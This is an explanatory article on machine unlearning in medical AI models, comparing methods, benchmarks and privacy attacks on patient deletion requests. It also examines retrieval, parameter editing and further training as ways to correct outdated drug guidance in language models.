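Suppose f = (1, 2) and η = 0.1. A retained patient with the same disease might have r = (1, 1), so their loss rises by 0.3. The loss hardly changes for a patient with an unrelated disease and r = (2, −1). *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports this pattern in language models. The model's answers deteriorated more on retained examples that were closer to the forget set in its internal representation.

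### Wrong labels and selected parameters

Relabelling gives each forgotten image a random wrong label and trains the model on it, so an image of a melanoma might be labelled a harmless mole. The loss has a lower bound, so training cannot diverge as it can with gradient ascent. But the model learns to misclassify such images, whereas a model retrained without them would still recognise most typical melanomas it had never seen.

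SalUn, the method of Fan and colleagues, limits relabelling to part of the network:

1. It calculates the gradient of the loss on the forget set for every parameter.
2. It freezes the half of the parameters with the smallest gradients, since they have the least to do with the forgotten images.
3. It trains the other half to minimise the loss on the forgotten images with wrong labels, plus α times the loss on the retained images with correct ones.

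On the photographs, SalUn took 2.7 minutes and retraining took 43. Across four measures, SalUn's results differed from the retrained model's by an average of 1.2 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for relabelling without the freeze and 4.1 for gradient ascent.

Results on medical images were more mixed. Falcao and Cordeiro (2025), in *Análise de Desaprendizado de Máquina em Modelos de Classificação de Imagens Médicas*, used SalUn to remove a random tenth of the training images from three classifiers. For blood cells and abdominal organs, accuracy on new images stayed within about one point of the retrained model's. For nine kinds of tissue on biopsy slides, accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 87.8% after retraining. Falcao and Cordeiro call SalUn's performance comparable to retraining, but their summary measure for the tissue slides, an average gap of 4 points, understates the 10-point loss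 on new patients' images.

### GRIN+ and imbalanced images

SalUn selects parameters that matter to the forgotten images, but many of these also matter to everyone else. Huang and Wang (2026), in *GRIN+*, look for parameters that matter to the forget set and little to the retain set:

score = |gradient on forget set| / (|gradient on retain set| + ε) × class weight

The small number ε prevents division by zero. The class weight is larger for diagnoses with few images in the forget set. GRIN+ changes only the highest-scoring parameters, for example the top 10%, and moves each one in proportion to the forget gradient minus the retain gradient.

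GRIN+ is meant to protect rare diagnoses, whose few images have little influence on the overall gradient, but its formulas probably do not achieve this. If one patient with one diagnosis withdraws, the class weight multiplies every score by the same number, so it cannot affect which parameters GRIN+ selects. Another factor is meant to shrink steps that conflict with the retained data. Huang and Wang define it using the absolute cosine between two single numbers, which is always 1, so with their setting it halves every step.

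GRIN+ was tested on three sets of images, and the task each time was to forget a random tenth of the training images. The tests checked for traces with a membership inference attack, which predicts from a model's outputs whether a record was in its training data. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Images | Accuracy on retained images, retrained model | Same, GRIN+ | Attack accuracy, GRIN+ | Speed compared with retraining |
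|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,023 brain scans, 4 classes | 83.6% | 84.1% | 49.9% | 17 times as fast |
| 2,357 skin images, 9 classes | 59.7% | 56.8% | 52.9% | 15 times as fast |
| 780 breast ultrasounds, 3 classes | 86.1% | 58.3% | 50.5% | 7 times as fast |

GRIN+ did well on the brain scans but lost 28 points on the ultrasounds, although Huang and Wang describe its accuracy as stable across all three datasets. An older medical method in the same comparison kept 83.3% on the ultrasounds and was slightly faster. All these figures are averages over diagnoses, so they can't show whether rare diagnoses fared better, which was the purpose of GRIN+.

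The attack would not have revealed the damage to the ultrasound model. It scored 55.5% against the model retrained without the forgotten images, so by this measure the damaged model looks more private than the retrained one. With only about 50 forgotten ultrasounds, a difference of 5 points can easily arise by chance.

### Three kinds of deletion request

REMEDI, the benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, uses hospital records from MIMIC-III. Two medical language models read what doctors knew at admission and predict which of ten common diagnoses apply. The training set has 30,257 records, and the benchmark simulates three kinds of request:

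- "distinct" requests for 64 to 512 randomly chosen records, as when individual patients withdraw
- "concurrent" requests for 64 to 256 records, half of which resemble records that stay
- "large-scale" requests for 3% to 5% of the training set, as when a data-sharing agreement ends

The table shows one model's results after a concurrent request for 128 records. F1 combines the share of true diagnoses that the model finds with the share of its diagnoses that are right. The attack score is 2 × |attack accuracy − 0.5|, so 0 means the attack does no better than guessing and 1 means it is always right.

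| Version | F1, new records | F1, forgotten records | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Retrained | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Combined objective | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| SCRUB | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

Gradient ascent alone ruined the model. Sharma and colleagues write that they kept the training stage with the lowest validation score for each method, which may make the collapse look worse than it had to. Adding the retain set to the objective prevented the collapse, but with the other language model this combination deteriorated once a request exceeded 512 records.

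Sharma and colleagues judge SCRUB the best method overall. It trains the model to give different outputs from the original model on the forget set and the same outputs on the retain set. But its F1 on the forgotten records was slightly higher than the original model's, so it may have preserved accuracy by forgetting very little. The attack cannot settle this, because it was right only 52% of the time against the original model, which had been trained on all of those records. Failing to detect them after unlearning therefore would not show that the model had forgotten them.

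### Forgetting one patient or a whole disease

Concurrent requests raise the question of what happens to similar patients whose data are kept. REMEDI does not report results for these patients separately, but Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) do in *AMNESIA*. They sorted 8,820 patient notes from published case reports into 11 disease categories and had a language model write eight questions about each note, 70,560 in all. Half are about facts in the note, and half require reasoning from several findings. They trained Llama 3-8B, an open-weight language model, on the notes and six of the questions per patient, and kept the other two for testing.

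They then tried four unlearning methods on 5% to 25% of the patients, chosen either at random or from a single disease category. They measured utility (the quality of answers about retained patients) and forgetting (how far answers about forgotten patients depart from the correct ones). Both scores run from 0 to 1.

When the patients to be forgotten were chosen at random, two of the methods (RMU and SimNPO) kept utility high but had forgetting scores below 0.15, so the model still answered most questions about the patients it was supposed to forget. A third, KL-Min, scored above 0.9 on forgetting, but its utility was close to zero because the model produced strings of repeated words. The fourth, GradDiff, kept its utility when forgetting up to 15% of patients, but its utility collapsed at 20%.

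When cancer patients were forgotten, however, larger requests raised the forgetting score with RMU and SimNPO but lowered utility for the cancer patients who were retained. Utility for them was about 0.83 when 5% of all patients were forgotten and about 0.37 at 25%, while for patients with other diseases it stayed between 0.90 and 0.95. With GradDiff and KL-Min, utility for the retained cancer patients was close to zero.

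The largest cancer request covered 2,205 of the 2,669 cancer patients. These questions concern the 464 who stayed, and the original model had trained on those same questions. A model retrained without the 2,205 would also have trained on them and would probably still answer them well, even with so few cancer cases left. Davoudi and colleagues compared the edited models only with the original, so nobody has measured how much of the loss retraining would have avoided.

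The model should change very little when a single patient withdraws, but it is hard to isolate that patient's influence without disturbing anything else. If most of a disease group withdraws, the model should change more, but an edit aimed at the group easily affects the patients who stay. The smallest request in AMNESIA covered 441 patients and the smallest in REMEDI covered 64 records, so neither benchmark tests the withdrawal of a single patient, which is probably the request hospitals will receive most often.

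The harm can also spread to other groups. In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, Haruna (2026) made an image model forget the category "young female" in photographs of faces. The model then labelled young women's faces as "old female", the nearest remaining category. Similarly, a skin model made to forget one kind of lesion could mislabel those lesions as the kind that looks most similar, which would cause a false alarm or false reassurance.

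Patients with rare diseases are probably at particular risk. If 20 people in the training data have a disease, one withdrawal removes 5% of the patients the model can learn it from, and the edit may disturb what it learned from the other 19. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) gives indirect evidence. Pruning deletes parameters to make a network smaller, and in medical image classifiers it generally harmed recognition of rare diseases earlier and more than recognition of common ones. The paper suggests this is because a network learns several redundant ways of recognising a common disease but only a few for a rare one. Unlearning also changes selected parameters, but it is a different operation, and none of the medical unlearning studies here reports accuracy for each rare diagnosis.

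### Why failure on a forgotten scan is the wrong goal

In *To forget is to preserve*, Singh, Singh and Arora (2026) counted an unlearning method as successful if the model could no longer outline a withdrawn patient's brain scan. They fine-tuned a network that separates brain from background on three-dimensional scans from ten people, then tried to make it forget two of them. They measured the overlap between the network's outline and an expert's with the Dice score, which is 0 for no overlap and 1 for a perfect match.

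Their best method, Noisy Label, gave every point in the two forgotten scans a random label, brain or background. After 50 passes through the data, the Dice score had fallen from 0.92 to 0.06 on the forgotten scans and from 0.91 to 0.76 on the eight retained scans. A version of the combined objective also looked reasonable after 20 passes, with a score of 0.86 on the retained scans, but after 50 its score had fallen to 0.46 on those scans and to zero on the forgotten ones. Another method ended with a higher score on the forgotten scans than on the retained ones.

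A retrained network would have behaved differently. Brains look much alike, so a network trained on eight people should outline a ninth person's brain fairly well. *Lethe* (Chen and Shu, 2026) measured this effect in a benchmark of 12 unlearning methods on medical images. It simulated groups of hospitals training a shared model, then removed one hospital and retrained the model without it. On three sets of endoscopy and skin images, the Dice score for the removed hospital's images changed little, going from 0.570 to 0.557, from 0.700 to 0.697 and from 0.860 to 0.864.

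By that standard, Noisy Label failed, with a score of 0.06. If a patient who had withdrawn came back for another scan, the network might be unable to read it. The failure could also reveal that the patient had withdrawn, because the network does much worse on their scan than on a stranger's. The same objection applies to *Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (2025), which tried to suppress what a model had learned from groups of patients defined by their anatomy or by the imaging device. Its method "outperformed" retraining on a ratio of forgetting to retention, but suppressing a group more strongly than retraining would is a different task from removing its data.

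Approximate unlearning also saved little time in the brain study. Fine-tuning the original network on all ten scans took 400 seconds, so repeating it on eight should take about 320. Noisy Label took 197 seconds, about two minutes less, but reduced overlap on the retained scans by 15 points. Singh and colleagues did not retrain a network for comparison and left membership tests to future work.

### Testing for traces, on average and patient by patient

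Matching a retrained model's accuracy is necessary but is weak evidence that the data have been removed. In Lethe, gradient ascent on one set of endoscopy images gave Dice scores within 0.01 of the retrained model's on both forgotten and retained images, but a membership inference attack against the same model scored 0.769, where 0.5 means guessing. When other hospitals have similar patients, removing one hospital's data hardly changes accuracy even if the removal is exact. Chen and Shu conclude that the trace of membership then remains to be erased.

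The result depends on the kind of attack. An average, or population, attack uses one rule for everybody, such as "if the model gives the right diagnosis a probability above 80%, the patient was in the training data". An easy scan of a typical pneumonia might get 95% whether or not the model trained on it. An unusual one might get 20% from a model that never trained on it and 60% from a model that trained on it and then supposedly unlearned it. The 80% rule gives the same answer for each scan whether or not the model trained on it, so it can't reveal whether either patient was in the training data.

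A per-patient attack uses a separate rule for each person. The tester trains many stand-in models, some with the patient's record and some without it, and then makes the first group unlearn the record. The tester then checks which group the real model's output resembles. For the unusual pneumonia, an output of 60% clearly fits the first group.

Suppose a tester mixes 1,000 withdrawn patients with 1,000 people whose data the model never saw. The model's outputs make 20 of the withdrawn patients identifiable with near certainty, but the other 980 look the same as the people whose data it never saw. The first attack has to classify everyone, so it identifies those 20 and guesses about the others. The second attack flags people only when the evidence is nearly conclusive.

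| | Withdrawn patients flagged | Strangers flagged | Overall accuracy | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers for everyone | 510 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Flags only near-certain cases | 20 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 | 51.0% | 95.2% |

Both attacks are about as accurate as guessing, and on REMEDI's scale the first would score 0.01, the same as SCRUB. But anyone the second attack flags was almost certainly in the training data, and if the model came from an HIV clinic, being in that data is enough to reveal a diagnosis. A useful test therefore measures how many forgotten patients an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few others.

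Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, found that attacks tailored to each example were much stronger than attacks that used the same test for every example, against both image and language models. Unlearning protected some forgotten examples and left others more exposed. With two leading methods, more than half of the examples that nobody had asked to remove also became easier to identify as training data. One patient's withdrawal could therefore reduce the privacy of patients whose data remains.

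Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, add that random samples understate the danger because most examples are safe, so they looked for vulnerable examples and attacked those. When the unlearning was done by gradient ascent, their attack found at least 20% of the targeted everyday photographs while wrongly flagging 1% of others, and up to 54% of the targeted fragments of general text. Chen and Shu found smaller leaks on medical images. Their average attack stayed close to chance, while their per-patient attack scored up to 0.57 on blood-cell images and about 0.5 on three other sets.

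The main drawback of the per-patient test is the expense of training many stand-in models. A maker that can afford to train dozens of them can usually afford to retrain the real one once.

### Brief further training as a test

Information can also stay in a model without affecting its ordinary answers. A tester can check for this by briefly training the edited model on related material and seeing whether the knowledge that seemed lost comes back. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) describes a version of this test for language models, in which the training text covers the forgotten topic but leaves out the answers to the test questions. If the model can then answer those questions again, the edit had suppressed the knowledge instead of removing it.

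The result needs a control. Chen and Shu had image models forget a whole diagnostic class, then trained them again on images of that class. Three passes restored it, even in a model retrained from scratch without the class, because the visual features that model had learned from other classes made the missing one easy to learn. Recovery therefore points to leftover data only if the edited model recovers faster than the retrained one.

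Much recent evidence shows that unlearned information can return, though the studies cited here did not use medical models. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless text about different people could bring back forgotten answers if it shared the forgotten text's format. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that forgotten information also returned after training on unrelated material. Neither case requires an attacker. Hospital notes often follow fixed templates, so a routine update on new patients' notes could conceivably revive information that an earlier edit had suppressed. A maker that tests for forgetting only on the day of the edit would miss this.

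The length of training also matters. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks soon stopped using certain rules when trained on data that lacked them. For a while, they could still relearn most of these rules much faster than a new network could, but this advantage disappeared after much longer training. This suggests that quick edits may be the most likely to leave traces behind, and that longer edits would save less computation.

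*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) tested a measure of how accessible forgotten knowledge remains inside a model. Models with higher scores needed fewer training steps to recover the forgotten knowledge (a correlation of −0.70), but the measure predicted which individual items would return hardly better than chance. A maker could therefore learn that an edited model is prone to recovering removed data, but could not tell a particular patient whether their record might return.

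### A stopgap between retrainings, or an untested update?

The main argument for approximate unlearning is that it is faster than retraining. On the tissue slides, SalUn took under 8 minutes and retraining took 160. Without an edit, a model keeps the full influence of everyone who has withdrawn until the next scheduled retraining. An edit that removes most of that influence for most of those people is an improvement, and the next retraining can remove the rest. Retraining a large language model after every withdrawal is not feasible, so the realistic alternative to an imperfect edit may be to do nothing for years.

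However, an edit changes a medical device's outputs, so it is an update like any other. Davoudi and colleagues warn that treating any of the methods they tested as fulfilling a deletion request would create "a false sense of privacy compliance". They also point out that a batch of requests could worsen care for patients who made no request. The evidence on accuracy supports them. An edit lowered accuracy by 10 points on one set of images and 28 on another, and a maker that skipped the usual comparison with the old version would have released both edited models.

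The edit loses much of its advantage for ordinary hospital models once it has to pass those tests. Saving two and a half hours of computing matters little if collecting confirmed cases and running the new version silently take weeks. If the hospital retrains monthly, the exact version might be ready almost as soon. Editing looks more worthwhile for models that are very expensive to retrain, but AMNESIA tested a language model of only modest size, and the methods mostly removed too little of the data's influence or broke the model.

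A maker could try to approve the unlearning procedure once instead of testing every edit. During development, it would unlearn sample patients, compare the results with retrained models, and run the per-patient attacks. It would then apply the same settings to real requests, so the same stand-in models would serve many withdrawals. It is somewhat encouraging that the damage in Chen and Shu's benchmark did not build up when hospitals left one after another.

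Large removal requests are a problem for this plan. One method that Fan and colleagues tested produced a model that differed from the retrained one by 2.7 points after removing 10% of the images and by 8.1 points after removing 50%. GradDiff worked when removing 15% of patients but failed at 20%. An approved procedure would therefore need a cap on how many patients it may remove, in total and from any one disease, before the maker has to retrain. Each edited version would still need a quick check on the patients most like those whose data was removed, with a separate limit on the loss of accuracy, because the overall figures are the least likely to show the harm.

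## Replacing outdated or wrong medical knowledge

When a recommended drug dose changes, a language model's developer can supply current guidance with each question, edit the parameters that store the old dose, or train the model further on new texts. Unlearning the old dose would not teach the model the new one.

### Why reversed advice persists

In its original training, a language model does best by giving each possible next word the probability it has in the training text. Suppose 900 web pages give a drug's maximum dose as 40 mg and 100 newer pages give it as 20 mg. Without other clues, the model will give 40 mg a probability of 90%. Old and new pages adjust the parameters in the same way, and no parameter records the date of a claim.

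*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on medical conclusions that had changed. The study used Cochrane reviews published from 2000 to January 2024, each of which pools the evidence on a medical question. An AI model turned each review into a question with one of three answers: supported, refuted or not enough information. The answer had changed for 512 of the 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. In 2011, for example, reviewers found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 they had concluded that the antibiotics may do so.

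The models gave the outdated answer to between 32% and 41% of the 512 questions, while guessing among three answers would produce it 33% of the time. Vladika and colleagues call this consistent reliance on outdated knowledge, but their full set of 16,501 questions is better evidence. Average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year, although the models' training data ran to 2023. The team also found more mentions of older reviews than newer ones in the public training text of one model, OLMo 2.

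A 2026 successor, *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues), separates outdated knowledge from guessing, using 721 questions about guidelines that had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, the old one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the old one 15.1% and either wrong answer 2.9%, so most of its errors were outdated advice. Accuracy declined gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop for those issued after the training data ended.

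For each year from 2000 to 2026, the team also asked GPT-5 whether a recommendation was valid. It switched from the old advice to the new at about the right year in only 3.6% of cases. In 78%, its answers followed no coherent pattern over time.

### What has to change when a dose is lowered

Suppose a regulator halves the maximum adult dose of drug X and forbids its use with drug Y, which raises the level of X in the blood.

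| Patients | Old advice | New advice |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | At most 40 mg a day | At most 20 mg a day |
| Adults taking drug Y | At most 20 mg a day | Do not use X |
| Adults with severe kidney disease | Half the adult maximum, 20 mg | Half the adult maximum, 10 mg |
| Children | 0.5 mg per kg, up to 40 mg | 0.5 mg per kg, up to 20 mg |
| Adults for whom 20 mg does not work | Raise the dose to 40 mg | Try another drug |

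The regulator's notice covers only the first two rows. A clinician has to confirm the others, because a lower adult limit does not automatically determine how they should change. But if the advice for children stayed the same, a 60 kg teenager could get 30 mg, which is more than the new adult limit.

### Retrieving current guidance

With retrieval, the maker keeps guidelines and drug labels in a searchable store. When a clinician asks a question, the software finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes an answer from the prompt and its own parameters. To update the system, the maker replaces a passage and leaves the model unchanged.

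After the maker of drug X replaces the label, the software should give 20 mg as the adult maximum. But the store may also hold a hospital's kidney policy that lists 20 mg as a reduced dose. The policy doesn't mention the old maximum of 40 mg, so a search for "40 mg" would not find it. The patient's notes may also contain an old plan to raise the dose to 40 mg, and if the clinician only asks for a summary of those notes, the software may not search for guidance at all.

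A model may apply only part of the right passage even when it is in the prompt. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 guideline revisions, including 152 changes to doses or schedules. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but fully applied it in only 77.9%. For example, an answer might state the new treatment but leave out the condition that limits who should get it.

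Some omissions are harmless. Two clinicians checked 300 answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and found 144 incomplete, but only 61 of those were clinically wrong. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of answers containing outdated advice from 5.9% to 4.3%, but barely raised the share that fully applied the change, from 58.5% to 59.3%. The prompt included the old recommendation, so some of the outdated advice may have come from the prompt rather than the model's parameters. A maker can avoid that source of error by removing superseded passages from the store.

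### When retrieved guidance contradicts the model

Models usually follow the retrieved text, which helps only if the text is right. In *ClashEval* (2024), when the text was right and the model's own answer was wrong, GPT-4o followed the text 90% of the time. When the text was wrong and the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o still followed the text 61% of the time, and Claude Opus 31%. If a hospital leaves the old label for drug X in its store, a model that has learned the new dose could therefore still give the old one.

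Retrieved documents can also contradict each other. Guan and colleagues tested GPT-5 with two sets of search tools. One raised its accuracy on current guidelines from 79.7% to 85.3%, and the other lowered it from 79.7% to 76.6%. In one failure, the software had found the correct guideline, but a web search added conflicting documents and the model answered wrongly. The team attributes the error to this conflict.

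*CLEAR* (2026) describes a system that handles such conflicts explicitly by comparing separate answers from the model's parameters, a curated local store and a new search. It then keeps the existing conclusion, revises it or searches again, depending on the evidence. One safeguard stops weak new evidence from overturning a well-supported answer, while another allows credible new evidence to challenge it. For drug X, the first safeguard could do harm if it treated a single new notice as weak evidence against many older sources that agree. The system would need to give a regulator's latest notice more weight than any number of older pages.

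### Editing the parameters that carry a fact

Locate-then-edit methods assume that a language model stores many facts in particular layers. The best known is ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It first disrupts the model's internal activity and restores it piece by piece to find which layer brings back the old answer. It then changes that layer's parameters so that the same question produces the new answer.

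Let k be the pattern of activity that "the maximum dose of drug X" produces at the layer, and W the layer's matrix of parameters. The layer's output is Wk, which leads to the answer "40 mg". If v is an output that leads to "20 mg", the simplest edit is:

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. For any other question, with pattern q:

change in output = (v − Wk) × (k · q) / (k · k)

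The share of the change that a question gets equals its overlap, (k · q)/(k · k). A rephrased question with an overlap of 0.9 gets 90% of the change, but a question about another drug with an overlap of 0.3 gets 30% when it should get none. ROME uses statistics about other text to reduce this spillover, but the edit still spreads according to similarity inside the network, which may not match what is medically related.

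Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, evaluated editing on medical exam questions that models had answered wrongly. After each edit, they repeated the question, tested the same knowledge in a new clinical scenario, and asked unrelated questions the model had previously answered correctly. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one of the two exam collections.

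| Method | Edited question right | New scenario right | Unrelated questions still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 32.7% | 29.6% | 61.6% |
| MEMIT, which edits several layers | 28.3% | 25.2% | 64.8% |
| AlphaEdit, which tries to protect other facts | 43.9% | 31.2% | 86.7% |

In earlier tests on general facts, reported success rates were above 90%. The original exam questions have four options, so guessing would score 25% if the test kept that format. Editing in an explanation along with the answer raised the average score by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model.

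Xia, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MedREK*, had more success with edits, but the edits worked much less often when the question was rephrased. After editing with MEMIT, a medical model gave the new answer 70% of the time when the question kept its original wording and 47% when it was rephrased. These edits replaced true facts with false ones, such as the wrong vitamin for an enzyme deficiency, so a true correction might fit better with the rest of the model's knowledge.

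Reasoning from an edited fact is harder than recalling it. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes models that can name a new prime minister after an edit but cannot infer that person's party. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026), inserting a fact at several layers raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, a 96% increase, which implies a rise from about 16% to about 32%. The stronger edit also interfered more with other answers. Neither test was medical, and Chen and colleagues left multi-step reasoning to future work.

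For drug X, an edit to the adult maximum could leave the kidney dose at 20 mg, because the model may have learned that figure separately. Adults with severe kidney disease would then get the same maximum as other adults. The edit could also change doses that should stay the same. *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (Yi, Lever and colleagues, 2025) found that editing is less effective when one subject has several right answers, as a drug with different doses for different patients does. If "20 mg" also replaced the children's dose, a 10 kg toddler would get four times the correct 5 mg.

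The maker could edit all five rows together. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) found that jointly editing linked facts improved scores on multi-step questions by 9.4% over the best alternative. But 30 such dose changes a year would mean 150 edits, and repeated edits damage the model. After 50 edits with MEMIT, Chen and colleagues' Llama models scored zero on general knowledge and arithmetic and produced nonsense. AlphaEdit largely preserved those abilities after 100 edits, but accuracy on a separate set of medical questions fell by 9.5 points on the larger Llama model and 28.3 points on a Qwen model.

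### Further training on new texts

Further training can cover many facts at once, but simply training a model on new guidelines may achieve little. *MedGUIDE* (2025) trained models on 55 decision trees from US cancer guidelines, and most of the models improved only marginally.

In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) instead built practice cases from cancer recommendations that a model had rejected. They compared this training with retrieval and editing on Qwen3-4B, then tested it on 1,992 cancer-staging cases and on HealthBench Professional, a set of clinicians' real requests to a chatbot.

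| Update | Staging accuracy | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Training on matching questions | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Training on short-answer questions | 62.7% | 0.253 |
| Plain retrieval | 59.6% | 0.177 |
| Editing with AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 0.087 |

In the matching questions, several similar cases shared one list of answers, so the model had to learn which recommendation applied to each case. This was the only test to compare all three remedies on the same updates, and training worked best. But the model was small, and a larger one might make better use of retrieved text. The test also covered staging but not doses.

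For drug X, the maker would write practice cases for every row of the table, including children of different weights, and mix in older material to limit forgetting. Training changes the probability of each answer, so the model can still give the old dose. If the odds of "20 mg" against "40 mg" start at 1 to 9 and training multiplies them by 50, the model will still say "40 mg" about 15% of the time. Patients not covered by the practice cases, such as those with both kidney disease and a low body weight, may still get advice based on the old limit. The maker also has to check that training has not changed the model's behavior on unrelated questions.

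An outdated test can make a successful update look like a failure. Huang and colleagues found that only 43.8% of MedGUIDE's lung-cancer questions still agreed with the current guideline, and every updated model scored lower on those questions than the original did. A maker that updates its model to recommend a lower dose of drug X also has to correct its test answers, or it may wrongly reject the new version.

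### Inspecting and reversing a correction

Retrieval is the easiest remedy to inspect and reverse. The maker can read every passage in the store, log which ones the software supplied for each answer, and restore an old passage if the new one is wrong. But as Zeng and colleagues' results show, the log does not prove that the model followed the passages it was given.

Xia and colleagues' own method also stores corrections outside the model's parameters, as separate entries that the software looks up, so a maker can list and delete them. However, the software can retrieve the wrong entry. An earlier method of this kind used the entry for camostat to answer a question about interactions with the drug clofedanol. With 100 corrections stored, Xia and colleagues' method found the right entry for 99.7% of the questions that had a correction on one benchmark, but it also retrieved an entry for about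 5% to 7% of questions that needed none.

A maker that has kept the original parameters can undo all its edits exactly. Undoing one edit among many is less certain, because the software calculated later edits from parameters that already included it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) found that an analyst can often recover the old answer from the edited parameters alone, though how closely the model returns to its original behaviour varies. Further training is the hardest to inspect, because nobody can tell from the parameters which doses have changed. If the maker trained a separate adapter, the maker can remove the whole update but not the correction for drug X alone.

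Whichever remedy the maker chooses, ordinary software can check the doses in an answer before anyone sees it. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) proposes a system that checks every safety answer against the official drug label. The paper also reports that general prose mentions a drug's benefits about twice as often as its safety limits, and that language models follow this pattern. For drug X, a program could block any answer that recommends more than 20 mg a day. The program would also need the patient's current medication list to catch a missing warning about drug Y.
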